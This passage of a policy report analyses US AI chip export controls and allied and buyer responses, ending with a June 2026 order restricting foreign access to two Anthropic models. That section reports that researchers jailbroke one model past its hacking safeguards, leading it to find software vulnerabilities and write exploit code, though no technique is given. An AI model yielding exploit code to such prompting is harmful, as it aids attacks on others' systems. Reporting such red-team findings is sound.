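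These arrangements are faster than Wassenaar, and no opponent has a veto. But the US government, rather than a neutral body, decides whether two countries' controls are equivalent, through the list of exempt countries in its regulations.

### Pax Silica

The largest of the new groupings is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished chips. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration. The Netherlands attended the first meeting but did not sign until June 2026, when Germany and Argentina also joined, as IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reported. By then Pax Silica had 24 members, and 35 countries had signed a looser American statement on AI opportunity.

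The declaration is political and doesn't bind its members. It commits them in general terms to work together on supply chains and to protect sensitive technology. In IANS's *AI security* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs the initiative, described it as flexible and "a two-way street", and listed its concrete projects:

- "Pax Pass", a logistics platform that Panama is to introduce with $50 million of American aid;
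- "Foundry School", a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University;
- an economic security zone in the Philippines.

None of these is an export control or requires a toolmaker to turn down a Chinese order, which helps explain why the membership grew so fast. Dutch officials joined Pax Silica in the same month that their government was lobbying against tighter American equipment controls, and the two positions were consistent.

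Washington has since tried to make membership a firmer commitment. In August the State Department prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI statement to choose between the American coalition and Beijing's rival framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). Kazakhstan, which borders China, is a member. A government's signature on a general statement about opportunity isn't evidence that it would give up Chinese trade when asked to choose.

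### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close the gap between American and allied rules. According to Senator Ricketts's office (2026), the bill would stop the sale and servicing of key chipmaking tools throughout China and cut off every factory belonging to five Chinese chip companies, including Huawei and SMIC. Allies would have 150 days to make progress before the Commerce Department acted without them.

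The House committee's version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gave them longer. American officials would start negotiating at once and have 90 days to list the tools that China can't yet make in comparable quality and volume. By day 240 they would have to certify that every allied supplier had matched the American controls, or name those that hadn't. The Commerce Department could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days. After that it would have to control the tools of any country that had not complied, and could do so even if they contained only the smallest amount of controlled American content. It could lift these controls once the country adopted its own, but would have to restore them if the country later weakened its policy.

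Senator Andy Kim, a sponsor, said the bill "reinforces using diplomacy", as Manufacturing Dive reported. The Dutch government told POLITICO that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Both descriptions are fair, since American officials would negotiate but an ally that refused to agree would face nearly the same restrictions. It could still choose whether its own officials or American ones ruled on the licences.

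The committee's text also tries to protect American toolmakers from being disadvantaged by controls that allies don't match. It forbids officials from using the extension in a way that would harm the toolmakers' technological lead over allied competitors. The concern is legitimate, but to the Dutch government the provision can make a security measure look like help for the American rivals of ASML and Tokyo Electron.

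Dutch ministers have objected repeatedly. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" (People's Daily, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026). Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

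Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Germany has a stake because the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf are key suppliers to ASML. After the meeting, the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that Europe's own controls had "no leakage" (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reported that officials in Brussels were preparing for a possible clash with Washington.

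European companies may be obeying European rules, but those rules allow servicing that American rules forbid, so Šefčovič's claim about leakage doesn't address the American complaint.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned to argue against the MATCH Act in Washington on 9 and 10 December, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Democratic senator Ruben Gallego had suggested that the act was too broad and might have to wait until the new year, but the defence bill of 8 December included it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that negotiators had softened the act, though it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

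### Retaliation that lands on the ally

An ally that joins the controls also exposes its companies to Chinese retaliation. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its equipment rules, China said it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In October 2025 it announced rare earth controls that applied to goods made outside China and required case-by-case review for uses in advanced chipmaking. These could have affected ASML, TSMC and Samsung, but Beijing paused them as part of its truce with Washington. When American legislators tried to attach three chip bills to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

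The clearest case is Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and belongs to the Chinese group Wingtech. BIS put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024. Dutch court papers later showed that American officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption. On 29 September BIS's ownership rule extended the restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to gain power to block the company's decisions.

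China responded on 4 October by barring exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packages most of the chips the company makes in Europe. Within weeks carmakers were short of parts, and Honda had to cut production in North America. After the Trump–Xi deal of 30 October, which suspended the ownership rule, China began allowing shipments. The Dutch suspended their order on 19 November.

The Dutch economy minister denied acting under American pressure. He said that the chief executive's management of Nexperia threatened Europe's chip supply and technical knowledge, and an Amsterdam court separately suspended the chief executive over concerns about how he ran the company. So the Dutch were not simply carrying out American orders. The case still shows how unequal the risks are, because European carmakers suffered from the retaliation while the two larger powers negotiated its end.

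### Conviction and pressure

There is evidence that a security framing gave allies their own reason to coordinate. Taiwan is under threat of a Chinese attack and needed little persuading that Huawei is a security problem. The Dutch tightened their rules again in 2024 and 2025, and neither the Netherlands nor Japan repealed its equipment controls when the United States began to approve sales of H20 and H200 chips to China. If American pressure had been the only reason for the controls, that would have been an easy time to relax them. Even while attacking the MATCH Act, Šefčovič said the EU was ready for closer coordination with the United States "through dialogue and on an equal footing".

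American pressure still explains much of the timing and detail of the allies' controls. The Dutch began licensing the older ASML machines only after BIS had claimed authority over them, and years of American requests have not persuaded the Netherlands or Japan to stop their companies from servicing tools in China. If sovereignty were the only objection, the Dutch could adopt their own servicing ban. They haven't, which suggests that they also worry about lost revenue or doubt a ban would work. It might not work because, according to ChinaTalk, most of the engineers who service these tools in China are Chinese and could do the same work for another employer, though nobody knows how well China could replace the parts, especially for lithography machines.

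ChinaTalk also argues that worries about the alliance are exaggerated. Allies have put up with American threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO, so it says a few more export rules are unlikely to cause a break. That is probably right about a formal break, but controls also depend on customs and licensing officials in allied countries, who have to spot suspicious buyers and decide to investigate them. Although the United States can use the foreign direct product rule to force ASML to turn down an order, it can't use the rule to make Dutch officials search hard for front companies.

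US policy reversals weaken this cooperation further. Chatham House's complaint about erratic policy applies here too, and Park argues that uncertainty over whether Nvidia may sell to China damages the credibility of the whole effort. A Dutch minister who asks ASML to give up Chinese customers has to explain why Nvidia may keep some of its own. The US government can reply that selling chips keeps China dependent while selling tools helps it become independent, but the allies have little reason to think this strategy is settled.

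The MATCH Act might help with this, because a president couldn't trade away controls that Congress had written into law. The controls would last five years in the committee's version, which would give allies more certainty than they have had since 2022. Park says Washington should acknowledge that its allies bear uneven costs and offset those costs. The committee's text does little about the costs beyond requiring officials to report on what further incentives the allies might need.

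## How countries that buy chips weigh the American regime

The Dutch and Japanese governments have some influence over American policy because their companies make chipmaking machines that the United States needs. Most countries make neither the machines nor the chips, so their governments have to decide how far to rely on American hardware, knowing that Washington can change the terms.

Most countries that buy chips have so far chosen American hardware and accepted the conditions on it, while keeping Chinese investors and using Chinese models. When Washington put them in a lower tier, they lobbied Washington more than they turned to Beijing. There is little sign that the American rules have changed what these countries want from AI governance, though the latest rule is only weeks old.

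### What each option costs

| Option | Price | Capability | Autonomy | Exposure to a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American chips on American terms | High, plus the work of checking customers | The best available | Washington has a say in who uses the chips | It can stop new chips and support, but chips already installed keep running |
| Chinese chips | Often lower per chip, but a buyer needs more of them | Well behind, and in short supply | Fewer American conditions, more reliance on Beijing | China may need the chips itself, and Washington may penalise the buyer |
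| Chinese open-weight models | Free to download | Good enough for many uses | High, because the user can alter the model | Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, but the developer may not publish the next one |
| Some of each | Two sets of suppliers and engineers | Mixed | Highest | Using Chinese chips may endanger access to American ones |

Running a Chinese open-weight model on American chips is the easiest way for a country to hedge between the United States and China, and the American chip rules do little to stop it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough compute can run it. In September 2025, a university in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 released K2 Think, a model they built on Alibaba's Qwen and ran on chips from the American firm Cerebras.

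Using both American and Chinese chips is riskier. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. The following week a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to deploy 3,000 Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later.

A rough calculation shows why countries buy American chips despite the risk of a cut-off. Suppose American chips are worth 100 to a country if supplies continue and 20 if Washington cuts it off, while Chinese chips are worth 60. If *q* is the chance of a cut-off, the American chips are worth 100 − 80*q* on average, which beats the Chinese chips until *q* reaches one half. If Chinese chips improve to 80, the buyer should switch once *q* passes one quarter. Washington can therefore be unpredictable and still keep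 its buyers while American chips are far ahead, but each reversal is more likely to drive them to Chinese chips as the gap closes.

### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the Diffusion Rule to try to set terms for almost the whole world at once. Exporters would have had until 15 May to comply, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, and some security duties would have started only in January 2026.

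| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No national cap |
| Middle | Most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel, Singapore, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | The equivalent of about 50,000 H100s per country from 2025 to 2027, with ways to get more |
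| Restricted | States under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia | Almost none |

A middle-tier government could double its cap by agreeing with the United States on security standards. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s didn't count towards the cap. A company that met strict security conditions could install up to 320,000 in a country by the end of 2027. American cloud companies could win approval to build worldwide, but they had to keep at least half their AI computing power at home and could put no more than 7% of it in any one middle-tier country.

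The rule was itself an attempt at coordination. Countries could get more chips by adopting American standards for guarding them, and the largest training sites would stay in the United States and a few allied states. But BIS had decided alone which countries belonged in each tier.

The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. The rule put ten EU members in the favoured tier and left out seventeen, although the EU is a single market. Senior commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's government also protested. Poland spends a larger share of national income on defence than the United States does, and had reason to consider itself a close ally.

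Swiss officials raised their country's status with Washington. Israel lobbied for a place in the favoured tier, and could point out that it hosts Nvidia's largest development centre outside the United States. Indian companies worried that a cap would hold back plans for large data centres. When Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited the White House in February 2025, he and President Trump promised to cooperate on access to AI computing power and processors.

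Most of these countries probably had far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips at the time, so the cap would not have affected them immediately. They seem to have minded the ranking, and what it might mean for later purchases, at least as much as the cap. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that the rule would make middle-tier customers doubt American supply and look to China. Microsoft had sales at stake, but the governments' complaints suggest that they did have such doubts.

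BIS dropped the rule in May 2025 "amid protests from industry and U.S. partners and allies", according to Morrison Foerster. BIS said the rule would have harmed diplomatic relations by giving dozens of countries second-class status, and would have burdened American companies with new requirements. It announced the decision on the day Trump arrived in Riyadh, where he had chips to offer.

In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Egan (2025) argued that the rule, though rescinded, had shown other countries that the United States was willing and able to control their access to compute. Egan, a former Australian government official, thought that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage other countries to build a rival supply chain.

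### Megaspeed and the trade in rented compute

The American rules also distinguished between owning chips and using them. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reaffirmed that a Chinese-owned company needed a licence to buy chips abroad, but such a company could still rent computing power from somebody else's data centre. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) describes how Chinese firms turned to Southeast Asian data centres to train their models. The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that such remote access could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*).

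Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, became the best-known supplier. It bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across the region. Alice Huang, a former senior executive, reportedly helped arrange $12 billion of deals with Nvidia.

Megaspeed is accused of supplying computing power to Chinese technology companies from abroad. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that this was not illegal until BIS acted in November. BIS takes a stricter view of some earlier arrangements, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". Megaspeed is also accused of diverting chips to China itself, which would have broken the existing rules. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating, and Megaspeed denies breaking American controls.

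The US government was slow to act on its suspicions about Megaspeed. According to reports summarised by Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and delayed blacklisting the company for months although Bessent and others supported doing so. BIS added Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List on 23 November, after the scandal.

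In an earlier case, Singapore prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 with lying about who would use servers containing advanced chips. Some of the servers came from Super Micro. Garekar reports that, according to Singapore's home affairs ministry, the US Justice Department and the FBI gave little help with its inquiries despite repeated requests. If so, the two governments failed to coordinate on enforcement that both say they want, and resentment of the controls doesn't explain the failure.

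### The rule of November 2026

Since 19 November, a BIS rule has required exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in these countries would pass chips on, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

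The rule exempts buyers that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, as long as the seller reports the transactions. Amazon can therefore fill a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean company needs one. Garekar describes this as a two-tier operating environment for Singapore. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) made the same point about Thailand, where American cloud firms could gain an advantage over other operators.

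BIS also restricted rentals worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a state under an American arms embargo, such as China. Compute counts as significant above 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s, in one data centre or across several that share work.

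Running at 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the size that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would forbid. Chinese companies can still rent enough computing power abroad for modest projects, but frontier models require far more. The rule also has a narrow exemption for online retail and social media.

The restriction still applies after a chip is sold. An owner who bought chips for local customers needs a licence before renting more than the limit to Chinese customers. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". They also have to find out who ultimately owns their clients. Governments have a reason to help prevent evasion, because BIS warned that countries that tolerate it could face wider trade restrictions.

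The new rule names far fewer countries than the Diffusion Rule, but makes their access to chips less predictable. Under a cap, Malaysia would have known how many chips it could count on, whereas under a licensing system BIS decides one application at a time.

### The Gulf states

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have received the most from Washington. Exporters had needed licences to send them advanced chips since October 2023, which gave American officials leverage over both countries before the Diffusion Rule. The Emirati company G42 sold its Chinese investments and began removing Huawei equipment, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024.

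Trump's visit in May 2025 brought much larger promises. Egan records that the UAE agreement included a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, ten times what the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed over three years. According to press reports, about a fifth of the chips were meant for G42 and the rest for American companies. The Saudi agreements covered more than $80 billion of investment between Saudi Arabia and the United States.

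Deliveries came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. These are large purchases, but only a small part of what the leaders had announced.

G42, an Emirati AI company, changed its suppliers and partners to get American chips, which is the best evidence that controls can bring a country closer to the United States. But the Gulf states are unusual because they have cheap energy and money that American companies want, so they could negotiate terms that few other buyers would get. They have also kept using Chinese software. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, runs DeepSeek's model in its main data centre.

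### India

India sought access to American chips while trying not to rely on a single foreign supplier. By late 2025 the government's IndiaAI Mission had secured about 38,000 processors, mostly of American design, which it rents to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. Yet in January 2025 the information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, which would let Indians use them without sending data to China.

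In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica and issued a joint trade statement with the United States that promised more sales of processors for data centres. BIS left India off November's list. India moved closer to the United States after the Diffusion Rule was no longer in place, so the rule's cap is a poor explanation for the move. India had also banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps after a deadly border clash in 2020, and was unlikely to build its data centres on Huawei's chips whatever BIS did.

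### Southeast Asia

Southeast Asian governments have more to lose from the new rule. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, attributes part of the region's appeal to its professed neutrality, which let American computing power meet Chinese demand there. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, or 35% of all approved investment. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit, and China and Singapore each contributed about 38 billion.

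Financing slowed before BIS published the rule. Bankers told Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity operators had signed up for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Operators had reserved electricity in the hope of attracting Chinese clients. Both figures are industry estimates, made before anyone knew how freely BIS would grant licences.

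Malaysia's government accepted the American rules but questioned the accusations of re-exporting. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should follow the rules, but he had seen no evidence that tenants in Malaysia had re-exported chips and wanted to know who had done it. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Within days of BIS blacklisting the Megaspeed group, Malaysia's investment agency told operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the group's seven members.

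Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept that chips American companies make there can go only to the United States. But he said it would not let Washington stop companies from China or anywhere else from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He said of the need to attract foreign companies to the chip industry, "We have no other choice" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026).

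Anwar's refusal was firm, but it concerned chip factories, while BIS's rule mainly concerns who can use chips in data centres. Because the rule doesn't demand what he refused, he could defend Malaysia's openness to China without disobeying the United States. Five days later he called the matter quite worrying but under control for now, and assigned two ministers to assess the damage, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

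Singapore's answer was more guarded. Its ministries said they did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, including export controls. They also said they and American officials were exploring "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes the statement. Singapore was asking for better treatment under the American system, much as Poland and Israel had under the Diffusion Rule.

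Indonesia said it was reviewing the effects of the US curbs on AI chip exports (CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026)). Thailand's central bank forecast, with caveats, that the impact there would be limited (Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026)). Neither government announced retaliation or a switch to Chinese chips.

### Brazil

Brazil is the only Latin American country on the list (Lucas, 2026, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA*). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, found that the rule names no Brazilian company involved in diversion and gives no evidence of particular cases there. That makes Brazil's inclusion harder to defend than Malaysia's or Singapore's. BIS may have been thinking of future customers, since TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, has announced a large data centre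 in north-eastern Brazil. BIS may also have evidence that it can't publish.

Queiroz describes two likely effects on Brazil. Brazil created a tax scheme, Redata, to attract data centres, but a Brazilian company that uses it may now face an American licence requirement that an American competitor avoids. The Brazilian government also plans to spend about 1 billion reais on a public supercomputer, partly to reduce its dependence on foreign computing. The supercomputer may need thousands of advanced chips, and therefore the American government's permission.

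US chip controls are a basic difficulty for sovereign AI, meaning AI capability that a state can use without another state's permission. Brazil can own the building, the data and the model, and still be unable to buy the chips or choose its customers freely. President Lula's government responded to the US restriction by assessing its impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Egan had recommended a special partnership in July 2025 to draw Brazil closer to the United States, but sixteen months later Washington listed Brazil as a diversion risk.

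### Competing offers

The American government also offers buyers incentives. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating a programme to export complete AI packages, which combine chips, data centre equipment, models, security measures and applications. Groups of companies propose packages for particular countries or regions, and the government can support those it selects with diplomatic help and federal loans or guarantees.

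Egan similarly wanted the United States to keep the most powerful computing sites at home and among close allies, and to sell useful services and less powerful systems abroad so that fewer governments would want frontier computing of their own. That could suit a country that mainly wants AI for its hospitals or tax office, but it won't satisfy one that fears being cut off. That fear spread in Europe after the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

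Garekar saw a possible conflict between the November rule and American technology diplomacy in Southeast Asia. The United States is offering these countries its best technology while telling them they can't be trusted with it. But the exemption for American companies helps the export programme. A country that lets an American cloud company build and run its data centre avoids the new licence requirement, so the full package becomes easier to get than the chips alone. Foreign critics can reasonably ask whether BIS wrote the exemption to stop diversion or to win customers. The exemption does help stop diversion, because BIS can supervise American companies more easily, but local firms lose business whatever its purpose.

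China has fewer chips to offer. In 2025 Huawei reportedly offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia only small quantities. After the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said everyone in China had less advanced compute to work with. A country short of chips at home is unlikely to export many, though Alibaba has announced data centre investments abroad as well as in China.

China has mattered to Southeast Asia more as a customer for computing power than as a seller of chips. Chinese firms wanted to rent Nvidia chips in Johor, the Malaysian state where most of the new data centres are, but BIS has now restricted that business. This weakens China's influence in the short run. That influence could grow later if China makes enough chips to export, because Malaysia will have buildings and electricity that operators had reserved for Chinese tenants. Lau expects Chinese companies to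 rely on domestic chips in the long run and says the industry is progressing very fast.

### Which way the tiers pushed

Allies and buyers complained about the Diffusion Rule, but they mainly responded by negotiating with Washington. The Gulf states signed large agreements after the rule was gone. None of the middle-tier governments discussed here abandoned American chips for Chinese ones. But BIS never enforced the caps, so Smith's prediction of a turn to China remains untested.

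The November rule has so far led the Southeast Asian governments to comply and, to some extent, cooperate. Malaysia says it is working with both Singapore and the United States against chip smuggling. Eco-Business' opinion piece *The US-China AI chip war* distinguishes preventing diversion from choosing between American and Chinese technology. Malaysia has acted against diversion without choosing between the two countries' technology.

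Buyers are hedging mostly in ways that are easy and legal, by running Chinese models and welcoming Chinese investors. They have largely avoided Chinese AI chips, which are scarce and could endanger their access to American ones. They may continue to avoid them only as long as American chips are better.

An effect on AI governance is harder to find. The official responses to the November rule concern licences, customers, investment and reputation. They don't mention safety testing, limits on AI or who should write international rules. No government said it would change its position on those subjects in return for chips or in protest at losing them.

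Some countries took their positions on AI governance before the controls applied to them. Lula told the UN General Assembly in September 2024, four months before the Diffusion Rule, that he wanted governments to oversee AI together, with a seat for every state. Brazil's place on the diversion list may give him another argument for this, but it can't have been the reason. UN votes and decisions about joining Chinese-led bodies would be a better test of governance positions than trade ministers' statements about licences.

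## The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two AI models

US chip rules treat most allies better than rivals, but a Commerce Department order in June 2026 treated all foreigners alike. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner, French or Chinese, use two of its AI models. The company switched both models off worldwide, and Commerce lifted the order after 18 days. Allied leaders objected, but mainly by asking for secure access and common standards. The large sovereign AI programmes in Europe and Canada had started before the order.

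### From release to recall and back

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable was for general use and had safeguards that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations looking for weaknesses in their own systems. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

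Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable past its safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the administration, as Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

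On Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

A second letter, on 26 June, exempted listed "trusted partners" and the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. The exemption covered only Mythos, and Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations had to wait longer for Mythos, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company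 was still working with the government to extend access to international partners.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

According to Sacks, the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's account, in which the technique exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic later tested the claim and reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and thought both extraordinarily strong.

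Politics made the order harder to interpret. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated when Commerce issued the order against the company. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, though it did ask OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce published no reason for the order, so an allied government that might have wanted to support it couldn't tell whether the order was a response to a danger or to a quarrel between Washington and Anthropic.

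### When using a model counts as an export

In June, Commerce treated remote use of an AI model as an export for the first time. Earlier AI controls applied to things that someone could carry or copy, such as chips, and the Diffusion Rule would have covered model weights. A lawyer in Paris who uses Fable receives neither chips nor weights. She types a question and gets an answer from a model running on computers that Anthropic controls.

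The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence, starting immediately. BIS has often sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Commerce cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians, because it concerns goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

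The legal dispute is mostly about the word "release". Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses a model online never sees its weights or code. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power.

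Commerce could reply that using a model can amount to taking the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that engineers can sometimes work back from ordinary software to its source code, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and Commerce lifted it a week later.

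The speed of a cut-off matters more to foreign users than the legal theory behind it. Chips that are already installed keep running after a cut-off, but a company that uses a model over the internet loses access within hours.

### What allied governments said and did

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the six leaders other than the American president were "quite annoyed and upset". In public they were more measured. Newsday (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron of France thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He warned that nobody would buy American AI if it might be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, in *At G7, Macron says he expects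 progress on broadening access*).

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared dependence on a few models to the links between banks before the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," he said, but countries would be wrong not to diversify (Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026)). A European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called security a "shared challenge" and said the solution should not be "discriminatory against partners" (Dominican Republic Post's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026)). The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, avoided criticising Washington and called for closer cooperation. These press reports quote no British minister on the order.

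In July, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, defended the order as a brief restriction meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). The restriction was brief, but nobody abroad could have known on 12 June that it would be.

The table separates what governments had already begun from what they did or promised after the order.

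| Government | Under way before 12 June | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| France | Taking part in the EU programmes below | Macron promised more money for French AI |
| European Union | A €200 billion investment target for AI; a technology sovereignty package earlier in June | Pressed for joint work with Washington on frontier models |
| Canada | A national AI strategy, which Carney announced on 4 June | Discussed an international AI safety organisation with other governments (September) |
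| Britain | A £500 million investment phase for its Sovereign AI Unit (April) | Tested a Chinese model jointly with the United States (July) |

The largest programmes predate the order, so it cannot have caused them. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), for instance, came out a week before Commerce sent its letter. The clearest financial response is Macron's promise that France would raise the funding to avoid falling behind if international cooperation broke down, but Newsday's report gives no amount. The order may still have made existing programmes easier to defend in parliament. Its effect on budgets and procurement might take a year or more to appear.

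Companies can act faster than governments. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reports that firms including Coinbase and Shopify have adopted Chinese open-weight models. But those firms wanted to cut costs, so their adoption of these models is weak evidence that the order drove customers away.

### Access as a part of national defence

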